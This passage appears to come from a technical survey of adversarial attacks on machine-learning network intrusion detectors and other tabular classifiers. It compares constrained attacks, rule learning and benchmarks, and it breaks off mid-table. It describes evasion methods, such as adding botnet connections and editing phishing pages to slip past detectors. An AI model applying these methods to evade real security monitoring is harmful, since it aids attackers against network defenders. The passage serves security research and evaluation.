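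However, the detectors were weak to begin with. The NSL-KDD network labelled only 77% of test records correctly and the UNSW-NB15 network 75%, which the team describes as typical for these datasets. In the run just mentioned, the detector labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 attack records benign even without any changes, so the success rate covers only the other 3,884. Zaro's detectors, by comparison, missed hardly any attacks of the kinds in their training data.

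The rules were also incomplete. Nearly all the adversarial examples in that run changed the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, and increased num_access_files, which counts operations on access-control files in the payload. Records with these values are overwhelmingly benign in NSL-KDD, so the attack exploited a correlation in the dataset. A SYN flood cannot produce such a record, because it sends opening packets without completing the connection and so has no payload to contain file operations. But half-open connections and file operations both occur over TCP, so a rule that checks only the protocol accepts a record that combines them.

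### The same few changes for every record

Because the attack kept changing the same features, the team could reuse those changes. They counted how often it raised or lowered each feature, then applied the n most frequent changes together to records not used in the count. They call the result an adversarial sketch, which is a universal perturbation: a single alteration that works on many inputs.

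A sketch of only three features made some models mislabel over 80% of the test inputs. Larger sketches reached 100% on the network whose gradients had guided the original attack. An attacker using these sketches could do the calculations in advance and then disguise each new flow with almost no further computation.

The changes also worked on other networks of the same design, each trained on a separate fifth of the data. Across the traffic experiments, an average of 73% of the successful examples made individually for one network also fooled another, compared with 97% for the sketches. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that the individual examples lie just past one model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly.

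By the linear argument for adversarial examples, a record with few inputs should be harder to attack than an image. These results show how a skewed dataset can outweigh that difficulty. The team limited its sketches to changing 4% of inputs, which is about 31 pixels of a digit but only 5 inputs of an NSL-KDD record. Those 5 may still be enough if one of them almost always indicates benign traffic.

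Nishad and colleagues have since computed universal perturbations directly under constraints, rather than assembling them from individual attacks. They learn each perturbation from a set of correctly classified normal records. On their Internet of Medical Things dataset, learning from more records barely improved the results on unseen ones, as one would expect if the model has the same weakness on most records.

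### An attacker with five random features

Sheatsley and colleagues took random sets of NSL-KDD features away from the attacker and measured how often the attack still worked. This addresses the possible objection that the attack succeeds only because it changes features that matter to the attack itself, though they did not try to identify those features.

The experiment used the 317 attack records that the model was most confident about, which are presumably the hardest to disguise. It tested up to 1,500 random sets of features for each number of controllable features, for a total of 17.7 million attempts. The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker was limited to about 12 of the 41 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five.

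This is good evidence that a detector isn't safe just because an attacker can change only a few features. It is weaker evidence about any particular attacker, whose features are not a random selection. The average may combine feature sets that include a skewed column such as the service, where most attempts succeed, with sets where very few do. An attacker who controls five packet-timing features could succeed far more or less than 50% of the time. The test also used only NSL-KDD, where the shortcuts are unusually strong.

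### Learning rules by elimination

The team's 2021 paper uses a more general way of learning rules, an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks, so the remaining rules are consistent with all the data. It doesn't need examples of invalid records, which traffic datasets don't contain.

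Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two features, protocol and service. SSH, used for remote logins, runs only over TCP. NTP, which sets clocks, runs only over UDP. DNS, which looks up internet addresses, can use either. The data therefore contain four genuine combinations of protocol and service.

Each candidate rule names one protocol and one or two services, and requires a record to match at least one part. There are 12 such rules. Five of them show how the elimination works:

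| Candidate rule | Genuine record that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Protocol is TCP, or service is SSH | UDP with DNS |
| Protocol is TCP, or service is DNS | UDP with NTP |
| Protocol is TCP, or service is DNS or NTP | none |
| Protocol is UDP, or service is SSH | TCP with DNS |
| Protocol is UDP, or service is SSH or DNS | none |

Only two of the 12 rules remain, the ones marked "none". Together they require a UDP record to use DNS or NTP and a TCP record to use SSH or DNS, which is exactly the pattern in the data. NTP over TCP breaks the last rule in the table.

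Continuous features have too many values for this, so the team first grouped each one's values into ranges with a clustering algorithm. Each added feature also multiplies the number of candidate rules, so they reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They then learned 5,330 rules, including some that an expert would recognise, such as the rule that a rejected connection carries zero bytes.

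The form of the candidate rules determines how strict the learned rules are. Very detailed rules accept only the records in the training data, so they memorise the data instead of describing the domain. In another of the team's examples, two features have 16 possible combinations, and the rules are learned from four genuine records. The most detailed rules reject the other 12 combinations, while the simplest rules accept seven of the 16.

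For the experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues chose the simplest rules, in which each feature can appear with only one value, to give the attacker as much freedom as the method allows. This has a large effect even on the protocol example. Both of the surviving rules list two services, so neither would be a candidate, and the four genuine records eliminate all six simpler rules. With no rules left, NTP over TCP would count as valid.

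The opposite error, rejecting genuine traffic, was rare. When the team learned the rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of NSL-KDD's genuine test records broke at least one. The rules could also filter suspicious traffic, but here the team used them to test attacks.

### Repairing an invalid record

An adversarial example that breaks a rule may still be close to a valid one, so the team tried to repair invalid examples with DPLL, a standard algorithm for checking whether a set of logical rules can all hold at once. DPLL assigns values one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

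Suppose an attack changes the service in a TCP record from SSH to NTP. If the repair program can change only the protocol, it can switch to UDP, which is valid with NTP. If it can change only the service, it can choose DNS or go back to SSH, and going back to SSH would undo the attack. The detector then has to classify the repaired record, because the repair may have removed the change that caused the misclassification.

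In the experiments, the program could change at most 20% of the features, or two of the 11 traffic features. It chose the ones whose values satisfied the fewest rules. A higher limit would have let it repair more records, but the repaired records would have been less like the examples that had fooled the model.

The team also wanted each altered record to keep the behaviour of its class. For each kind of attack, they noted the minimum and maximum of every continuous feature and the categories that occurred, and altered records had to stay within those limits. In their example, distributed denial-of-service traffic has packet rates between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker can't disguise it by lowering the rate to 0.2.

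These limits would also restrict the repair in the SSH example. A record of an NTP time request doesn't help someone guess SSH passwords. If no attack of that class in the data used NTP, the class limits rule out such a record, even though NTP over UDP is valid traffic.

### How often the examples broke the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues ran PGD on the traffic data and on a set of phishing websites. Each step moved every continuous feature by up to 0.01 of its range. After more than 10 steps, at least 60% of the examples broke the learned rules on both datasets, and the share peaked at 82%. The rules were deliberately lenient and genuine traffic seldom broke them, so strict rules are unlikely to explain the high rate.

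The team also built a sparse attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). It combines PGD's repeated small steps with the saliency method, so each step changes only the most influential feature. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and the repair program could fix nearly all of those.

The comparison somewhat favors the sparse attack. If all 11 traffic features were continuous, 10 steps of PGD could move each by 0.1, for a total of 1.1. The sparse attack also takes 10 steps but changes only one feature per step, for a total of 0.1. Changing fewer features probably helps it respect the rules, but so does making a smaller total change.

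The paper's best-known figure is that enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy under attack. This result comes from the phishing data, so it does not measure protection for a NIDS. The team also counted every example it could not repair as correctly classified, which raised the figure. These made up about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data and could account for much of the gain.

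Under the same scoring, the model's measured accuracy on the traffic data rose as PGD took more steps, because more of the attack's examples became impossible to repair. A real attacker would have stopped earlier. The accuracy figure therefore depends on how well a particular attack and repair program work together, and it doesn't show how many valid adversarial records exist.

Enforcing the rules during the attack was harder than enforcing them afterwards. Rules with "or" can split the valid records into separate regions, called "archipelagos". This sometimes happened in preliminary tests, and the attack stayed near its starting point, so it could fail even when a suitable valid record existed elsewhere.

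### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

In 2020 the team wrote that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, and in 2021 that constrained domains are inherently more robust. The experiments behind these statements differ in several ways:

| | Sheatsley and colleagues, 2020 | Sheatsley and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD features | 41, as 123 inputs | 11 |
| Attack succeeds if | the record gets the label "benign" | the record gets any wrong label |
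| Domain rules | what occurs with each protocol | learned rules across all features |
| Limits for each attack class | none in the main experiment | yes |
| When the rules apply | at every step | in a repair after the attack |
| Example that cannot be made valid | does not arise | counts as correctly classified |

The class limits are probably the most important for an attacker on a network. The 2020 attack can turn a UDP flow with TFTP into a TCP flow with FTP. The new record may be valid, but the original sender was attacking or using a TFTP server, and FTP traffic wouldn't accomplish that. The 2020 rules address only validity, but *SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, argues that researchers should also require coherence with the attack class.

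In the 2021 experiments, an attack also succeeds if the detector mistakes a port scan for a flood, even though the detector would still raise an alarm. This goal is easier to reach than a benign label, so it should make the models look more vulnerable.

The choice of attack explains much of the remaining difference between the two papers. The 2021 paper obtained its largest effects with PGD, which moves every feature, while the 2020 paper used only sparse attacks. The sparse attack that the team tested in 2021 rarely broke the rules either. Both papers are therefore consistent with the view that constraints stop unmodified image attacks but do much less against attacks designed to follow the rules. In 2022 the team revised the 2020 paper as *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which again concludes that network constraints do not appear to add robustness.

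### Seven attacks and a filter

Later work has mostly confirmed that image attacks produce many invalid records. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* checked the output of several attacks and found that a large proportion was invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks. Typical faults are a negative duration, a yes-or-no feature with the value 0.3, and a record marked as both TCP and UDP.

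Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, compared seven attacks on a neural network and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. Their records come from NSL-KDD, so this figure is not independent evidence about newer devices, although they describe the work as a study of the Internet of Things.

They removed invalid examples instead of repairing them. Their filter rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1, requires exactly one protocol, and checks that the service and connection flag can occur with that protocol. The published algorithm covers only TCP and doesn't check continuous features, so a record with an impossible combination of rates can pass.

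FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD were poorly suited to the task because they change all the features. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, produced the fewest invalid examples. Grini and colleagues considered JSMA the most practical because it changes only a few features. Their view agrees with the 2021 results for sparse attacks.

They then tested whether the examples fooled other models, before and after filtering. The table gives their severity scores, in percent, for three of the attacks:

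| Target model | PGD, before → after | Carlini–Wagner, before → after | JSMA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 36.32 → 25.55 |
| Decision tree | 37.96 → 2.35 | 32.83 → 23.29 | 36.99 → 23.29 |
| Random forest | 48.03 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 41.61 → 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 35.39 → 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 → 0.16 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 23.83 → 9.98 |

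PGD loses almost all of its severity when examples that break the validity rules are filtered out, but Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps more than two thirds of its severity against the four models that are not neural networks. A developer who tested a random forest only with filtered PGD examples would conclude that it was nearly safe, although another attack scored 31.39 on the same model.

The severity scores need some caution because Grini and colleagues do not give a formula for them. If they count removed examples as failed attacks, the filtering alone explains part of the decline. Some of the filtered scores are also identical to two decimal places, such as the random forest's 4.27 for PGD, JSMA and two other attacks. Perhaps only a few records survived the filtering, and the forest misclassified the same ones whichever attack altered them.

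The team also generated examples from more complex networks. With a convolutional network, four of the attacks produced no valid examples. Grini and colleagues take this as a sign that complex models are more robust in constrained domains. But the network's gradients may instead lead these particular attacks to change features in combinations that the filter rejects. In that case, an attack that took the rules into account could still find valid examples.

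### Building the rules into the attack

Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) designed such an attack, *CPAD* (Constraint-Projected Adversarial Attack), for people who want to test their own detectors. It first separates the features it can change from those it must leave alone. It then repeatedly alters the most influential features in the first group and moves the record back to where it satisfies the constraints and resembles the permitted distribution of values.

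CPAD combines three earlier ideas. It fixes the features that define an attack, as Lin and colleagues did, chooses a few influential features, as the 2020 saliency attack did, and returns invalid records to the valid region, as the 2021 repair program did. Ntako Koungni and colleagues tested it on password guessing, denial of service from one or many sources, and bot traffic, using a deep neural network as the detector. They report that the altered records kept the characteristics of the attacks and evaded detection.

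This supports the view that an attack designed for the constraints can succeed where a standard image attack produces nonsense. But the evidence that the altered traffic is still malicious, like the class limits of 2021, relies on resemblance to earlier attacks, and that resemblance doesn't guarantee that the attack works.

### What an edited row cannot show

In all these experiments, a program writes the altered values directly into the detector's input, so none of them shows that an attacker could produce the same rows with packets.

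In NSL-KDD, the rows also depend on each other. Each connection contributes to the statistics of those that follow, up to two seconds or 100 connections later. If an attacker changes one connection in a flood so that it ends normally instead of with an error, the error rates in many later rows change too. The experiments edit each row while keeping the others fixed, so adversarial rows that are valid individually may be impossible as a sequence. The statistics also include other users' connections to the same server, which the attacker doesn't control.

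A row also cannot show whether the attack still works. Sheatsley and colleagues explained in 2020 why they did not test this. A flood that disables a small firm's network may not disrupt a government's, so a fair test needs an environment like the one the data came from. NSL-KDD's network is hard to recreate with modern hardware and software. Success is also hard to define for some attacks. For example, it is difficult to say whether the information from a port scan was useful to the person who ran it.

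In 2021 they added that testers would have to replay the altered traffic and observe what it does, which may be impossible if a dataset comes without the original packet captures. They used the class limits instead and checked by hand that these preserved the behaviour of each class, but checking feature values cannot replace observing the target.

The success rates therefore do not reliably estimate how often attackers could evade the same detector with packets. They are too high if the attacker cannot produce the required rows or if the altered attack no longer works. They can also be too low, because rules learned from data exclude anything the dataset does not contain. For example, an attacker could run a service over a protocol that the service never used in the training data, but the 2020 attack would not have included that combination.

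## Network traffic compared with credit, phishing and medical data

Running the same attacks with the same scoring on several datasets is a fair way to test whether network traffic is harder to attack than other tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues did this in 2024 with data on phishing websites, consumer loans, intensive-care patients and botnet traffic. Traffic at first looked by far the hardest to attack, but most of the difference disappeared when the attack had more time to search.

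### Botnet traffic in 756 columns

The traffic features come from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), a framework for attacks that keep related features consistent. *FENCE* uses three CTU-13 captures of Neris, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet). Its main detector labels computers instead of single flows. It groups each computer's connections by port over one minute, with separate columns for 17 common ports, such as 80 for web pages and 53 for DNS, and one group for all other ports.

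For each port, the row lists the total bytes, packets and seconds, the smallest and largest values for a single connection, and the number of TCP and UDP connections. This adds up to 756 features, of which the attacker can change the 432 that describe sent traffic.

The attacker can add connections but can't remove any, because the botnet needs the ones it already makes. No packet can exceed 1,500 bytes. Simonetto and colleagues' 360 relations for this dataset express limits of these two kinds. The total numbers of features and relations divide evenly among 18 port groups, giving each group 42 features (24 of them mutable) and 20 relations. The 360 relations are therefore probably the same 20 repeated for every port.

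Suppose an infected computer makes three connections on port 443, with 10, 20 and 30 packets. The row shows a total of 60, a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. If the attacker adds a connection with 87 packets, the total rises to 147 and the maximum to 87. New connections on that port can raise the total and the maximum, but cannot raise the minimum.

### An attack that adds whole connections

Chernikova and Oprea's attack on these features changes all the columns for a port together:

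1. It computes the gradient for every mutable feature and finds the port of the most influential one.
2. It adds a fixed number of TCP or UDP connections on that port.
3. It uses the gradient to choose the number of packets, adjusts bytes and duration within realistic limits, and updates the port's totals, minimums and maximums.
4. If the row has moved further than the budget allows, it halves the change until the row fits.

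The attack repeats these steps until the detector labels the row benign or the attempts run out. Against a neural network that had correctly labelled 397 of 407 botnet rows, it succeeded 99% of the time at an L2 distance of 16. In one example, 12 extra connections on port 443 were enough. Such a connection would consist of 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each and last just over seven minutes. The attacker can make these connections to a server they control without changing the botnet's other traffic. This is closer to a usable attack than an arbitrary edit to a row, although Chernikova and Oprea computed the log entries without sending the traffic.

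They also attacked a detector of malicious web domains, which used 89 features from a company's web traffic. An attack that chose features at random fooled this detector 91.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% when the gradient guided the choice. Random choices did poorly on the botnet features, where finding the right features apparently matters more.

The domain data also show why it helps to enforce rules during an attack rather than after it. When Chernikova and Oprea ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and then corrected the dependent features, only 2 of 412 examples still fooled the model.

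### CAPGD, a gradient attack with repairs

Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), develops an earlier method called CPGD. Both try to maximise

L′(x) = L(x) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

L measures the model's error, and each ωᵢ is one of the domain constraints. The penalty for a constraint is zero if the row satisfies it and grows with the size of the violation. For the limit on packet size, the penalty could be the number of bytes above 1,500. A step that increases L′ can therefore increase the model's error, reduce the violations, or both.

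CPGD rarely succeeded, and its quickly shrinking steps are a likely reason. In the 2024 experiments, it took ten steps, starting at a tenth of the budget ε and shrinking tenfold each time. If the attack scales gradients to unit length, as L2 attacks usually do, the ten steps together cover only about 11% of the budget.

CAPGD works as follows:

1. It runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.
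2. It begins with a step of 2ε along the gradient of L′ and projects the result back into the budget. To keep some momentum, it combines three quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one.
3. It repairs the row. If a rule defines one feature in terms of others, the attack recalculates that feature.
4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased L′, or if the best value has stopped improving.
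5. It returns the row with the highest L′, and a final check confirms that the row is valid, within budget and misclassified.

In the earlier padding example, if a step raises only the mean packet size, the repair corrects total bytes to 1,200 before the attack computes its next gradient. Later steps can then adjust if the higher total makes the flow look more malicious. If the repair runs only at the end, no steps remain to make that adjustment.

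### MOEVA and the combined attack

The other attack, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of altered copies of a row and produces 100 new candidates per round by combining and mutating them. It scores candidates on how wrong the model is about them, how far they are from the original row and how badly they break the rules, then keeps the best for the next round.

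MOEVA needs the model's scores but not its gradients. It can also jump to a distant row when every small step makes things worse, which helps if the rules split the valid rows into separate regions. It is slow because it has to evaluate thousands of candidates for each row.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Each succeeds on some rows where the other fails. In a comparison that also included another search method, CAPGD was the only method to succeed on 477 rows, and MOEVA was the only one to succeed on 953.

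### Four domains and five neural networks

The four datasets differ greatly in size and complexity:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Relations | Rows that the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | phishing sites |
| Consumer loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 | rejected loans |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 | patients who did not survive |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | botnet activity |

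Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weights inputs by their relevance. RLN adjusts how strongly it limits each weight, leaving most near zero. STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first learns patterns from rows without using their labels. On unaltered data, all five performed about as well as XGBoost.

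The attacks could move a row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. Robust accuracy is the share of rows in the attacked class that a model still labels correctly after the attack. Rows that the model mislabeled before the attack count as errors, and invalid adversarial examples count as correctly classified.

The table gives accuracy in percent without an attack, then under CAPGD, then under CAA:

| Model | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care | Botnet |
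|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 10.9 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 27.1 → 7.9 | 75.5 → 48.0 → 45.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 12.6 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.2 → 0.0 | 77.5 → 61.8 → 60.9 | 97.8 → 97.8 → 94.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 56.3 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.6 → 2.4 | 72.3 → 51.4 → 50.3 | 95.1 → 95.1 → 40.8 |
| STG | 93.3 → 72.6 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 55.5 → 53.6 | 77.6 → 65.1 → 63.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 19.3 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 6.3 → 0.4 | 79.7 → 10.2 → 5.3 | 96.1 → 96.1 → 0.0 |

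CAPGD lowered accuracy in every case except on botnet traffic, where it had no effect on any model. The genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues ran next made TabNet misclassify every botnet row and VIME more than half, so testing with CAPGD alone would have wrongly suggested that the traffic was immune.

CPGD had already made models look falsely robust on other data. It reduced TabTransformer's accuracy on phishing sites only from 93.6% to 91.9%, whereas CAPGD reduced it to 10.9%. Someone who relied on CPGD would have concluded that models in all four domains were fairly safe.

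Gradient-based attacks can also work on botnet features. Chernikova and Oprea's succeeded 99% of the time, though on a different network and with a nominally much larger distance budget. Neither paper shows that the two distance scales match, so the larger budget may explain some of the difference.

The rest may be due to how each attack changes the data. Chernikova and Oprea's attack adds a connection and updates all of the port's features at once. CAPGD changes each feature separately, then uses repairs and penalties to make them consistent. The repairs cover only rules that define a feature exactly, but most of the botnet rules set limits, such as a maximum packet size, so CAPGD must rely mostly on the penalties there. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Simonetto and colleagues found that the repairs made a clear difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy was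 6.3% with them and 30.4% without.

Class imbalance doesn't explain the results either. In tests on web domains, Chernikova and Oprea found that models were easier to attack when benign training examples greatly outnumbered malicious ones. They suggest that such a model leans towards the benign label, which the attacker wants. The botnet data are the most unbalanced of the four datasets, so this effect should have made models trained on them easier to attack.

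### More search breaks more models

Simonetto and colleagues then varied the number of rounds in the genetic search. On botnet traffic, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
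| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the standard setting of 100 rounds, RLN seemed almost as robust as TabTransformer and STG, but doubling the rounds to 200 lowered its robustness to 24.1%. Increasing the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100 made no difference on this dataset.

The longer search also means that botnet traffic is no longer the hardest domain to attack. Going from 100 to 1,000 rounds cuts the five models' average robust accuracy from 65% to 38% on traffic, but only from 45% to 42% on intensive-care data. The models were more accurate on traffic before the attack, so they also lost a larger share of their accuracy there. Average robust accuracy is still much lower on phishing sites (17%) and loans (13%).

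Raising the distance budget had much less effect on botnet traffic than on phishing data. When the budget rose from 0.5 to 5 on botnet traffic, RLN, STG and TabNet did not change, VIME fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, and TabTransformer fell from 95.3% to 86.5%. On phishing data, the same increase took STG from 58.0% to 0%. Distance was the main limit on the phishing attack, but the attack on botnet traffic mainly needed more time to find a suitable change.

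These searches also miss adversarial examples. On the loan data, raising the limit from 1 to 5 increased STG's robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.9%. The higher limit permits every change that the lower one does, so the attack must have missed examples that it found under the lower limit. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

L2 distance is also a poor fit for this kind of traffic. When an attacker adds one connection, several columns change, and L2 distance counts all of them even though the attacker made only one decision. The same problem occurs with padding.

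### Why two models held out

The results for TabTransformer and STG barely changed even after 1,000 rounds of search. These models may be robust within the smaller budgets, or the search may have failed to find rows they would misclassify.

Another possibility is that they rely on features the attacker can't change. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a larger benchmark that uses the same attack, reports that TabTransformer and STG have the same recall (95.3%) and precision (98.2% of their alarms are correct) on unaltered botnet data. They may have learned the same simple signal. If it lies in the 324 fixed columns, such as those for received traffic, no permitted change would affect it. The benchmark did not test this, but a test that froze groups of columns could.

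The choice of model clearly matters within a domain. Accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to 95.3% on the botnet data, and STG's is still 53.6% on loans, where most models' accuracy collapses. It is less clear that architecture explains these differences. The benchmark repeats its attacks with five random seeds, but accuracy on unaltered data is identical each time, so the repeats apparently use a single trained copy of each model. If TabNet were retrained, it might learn different signals and give a different result.

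The benchmark contains evidence that training can matter this much. It includes models trained on a mixture of real rows and synthetic rows from generative models. With synthetic rows from TableGAN, TabNet's robust accuracy on botnet traffic rose from 0% to 95.3%, and its precision and recall became the same as those of TabTransformer and STG. Perhaps the extra data led TabNet to use the same signal as those two models. Synthetic data do not help reliably, though, since VIME's robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 67.0% with TableGAN but fell to 22.9% with another generator, WGAN.

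Robust accuracy here covers only the malicious class, so a detector that always raises an alarm gets a perfect score. In one of these experiments, with a third generator, VIME reached 100% robust accuracy on botnet traffic because it labelled practically every row as botnet activity, with a precision of 0.7%. Simonetto and colleagues leave such failed models out of their main comparisons.

Chernikova and Oprea's botnet test sample is also small, at 407 rows. The later percentages are consistent with the same number (95.3%, for example, is 388 of 407). All 407 rows come from Neris, so the results provide little evidence about port scans, password guessing or even other botnets.

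### Attacks that ignore the rules give the wrong ranking

*Tabular Bench* adds a fifth dataset of Windows programs labelled as harmless or malicious, with 24,222 features but only seven relations. All five models kept at least 93% robust accuracy on it, so traffic is not the only domain where this attack can fail. The search has to find the few changes that matter among thousands of columns, and 100 rounds may not be enough, even though a table with so many inputs should be easy to attack according to the linear argument for adversarial examples. The botnet and program data have the most features of the five datasets, which could be why the attack did poorly on both.

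The benchmark also compares CAA with an attack that ignores the relations between features. The two give very different impressions of the same models, as their robust accuracies under standard training show:

| Model | Phishing, rules ignored | Phishing, rules followed | Botnet, rules ignored | Botnet, rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 10.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 8.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
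| STG | 59.6 | 58.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 49.5 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 11.0 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

On phishing data, the attack that ignores the rules makes RLN and TabTransformer look the safest, but they are the two weakest when the attack follows the rules. On botnet traffic, the attack that ignores the rules does not reveal that TabNet is vulnerable. A company that used this attack to choose a detector could pick one of the easiest to evade.

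A constraint can never help a perfect attacker, yet an attack with fewer restrictions does worse here. This is probably because the benchmark counts invalid rows as failures, even when they fool the model. A useful test needs an attack that searches among valid rows.

Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark also includes models they trained on adversarial examples, and this training made many of the models harder to attack. All of the benchmark's tasks have two classes because the team found no suitable public datasets with more. Two classes are reasonable for a NIDS when the attacker only wants to avoid an alarm.

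### Rules mined from data

People wrote the rules for these datasets by hand, so a comparison between domains also reflects how thorough those rules are. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from the data automatically. It tests this method on phishing sites, a bank's marketing records and census data on income, but not on network traffic.

These rules, called denial constraints, each list conditions that cannot all be true of a pair of rows. In the bank's data, for example, clients whom the bank had not contacted before always have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. If one such client is the reference row, a rule can forbid any row with the same number of previous contacts but a different outcome. In traffic data, a rule with a UDP flow as its reference could forbid any row with the same protocol and a TCP flag count above zero.

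Unlike Sheatsley and colleagues' rule learner, this method tolerates exceptions in up to 1% of the data, so a single malformed record doesn't remove a useful rule. To compare rule sets, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many genuine rows the rules accept and how many deliberately broken rows they catch. On the bank data, the results were:

| Rule set | Genuine rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
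|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues' method, 51,000 rules | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million denial constraints | 14.4% | 100% |

The older rules accept nearly all genuine rows but miss 92% of the broken ones. The largest set catches every broken row but also rejects most of the genuine data. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the set of 5,000 rules for their main tests.

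The attack adapts PGD to tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole numbers and switches categories only when the change agrees with the gradients over several steps. It then repeats the attack while freezing the least useful features one at a time. Finally, a solver changes as few of the remaining values as possible to satisfy the mined rules.

The choice of rules largely determined which domain looked hardest to attack. With Sheatsley and colleagues' rules, the attack produced valid, misclassified examples for 87.6% of phishing rows, 87.8% of bank rows and 83.2% of income rows. With 5,000 denial constraints and the same models and data, the figures were 58.5%, 27.3% and 32.4%, so phishing seemed about twice as easy to attack as the other two. Different rule lists could also explain some of the difference between botnet traffic and loans, but they wouldn't explain why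 the models differ so much on the same botnet data.

The phishing result also weakens the case that constraints protect a model, because the constraints looked much less protective under a better attack, as they did with CPGD and CAPGD. Sheatsley and colleagues had used the same kind of data and the same type of rules, and reported that at most 60% of their adversarial examples were both valid and misclassified. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute their higher rate mainly to better handling of mixed feature types and to repairs that change fewer features.

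They also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing pages. Using the altered rows as instructions, they edited each page's address and code by hand, and up to about 55% of the pages then evaded their detector. On one page, they lengthened the address by a character, removed a digit from it and added an email function to code that never runs, which left the page looking and working as before.

In this small trial, the mined rules did not make the attacks easier to carry out. An attack that only limited how many features it changed did equally well, because the rules did not capture subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. This problem could be worse for flow records. These denial constraints compare values but do no arithmetic, so they cannot express that total bytes equal packets times mean packet size. Anyone using the method on traffic would still have to add such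 identities by hand.

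## Attacks prepared on one model and used on another

Most of the attacks so far relied on the detector's gradients, scores or labels, which an outside attacker rarely has. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, note that usually only a detector's administrators know its details, and even the companies that buy one often don't fully know how it works. An outsider can learn about the detector by sending it traffic, or prepare examples on a surrogate model and hope they also work on the detector.

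The query attack ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) shows why the first route is expensive. It estimates the slope for each feature i from two scores:

slope ≈ (f(x + s·eᵢ) − f(x − s·eᵢ)) / 2s

Here f is the detector's score, s is the size of the test step, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. With the 42 features that Zaro left open, one full gradient takes 84 queries, and the attack needs many gradients. Each query is also a flow that could raise an alarm. Ennaji and colleagues therefore consider query attacks hardly feasible in practice. They propose inferring the detector's reactions from signs such as network delay, lost packets and processor load. An outsider might measure the delays, but reading the processor load would require access to the machine.

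They also object to many surrogate experiments because the surrogate is often trained on the target's own dataset. This objection applies to most of the experiments below.

### A tree with no slope

Tree ensembles are popular for classifying network traffic because they are accurate. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trained fifteen models on the same flow records. Five tree-based models, including a random forest and XGBoost, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on attacks and on normal traffic) of 0.98. The main neural network reached 0.95 and logistic regression 0.81.

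Their lack of a gradient also seems to protect trees from image attacks. Suppose the earlier decision tree raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5, and gives these scores:

- 0.1 if the flow has at most 450 bytes per second
- 0.9 if it has more than 450 bytes per second and a mean packet size below 120 bytes
- 0.2 if it has more than 450 bytes per second and a mean packet size of 120 bytes or more

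A client sends 10 packets containing 1,000 bytes in all over 2.2 seconds:

| Change to the flow | Bytes per second | Mean packet size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
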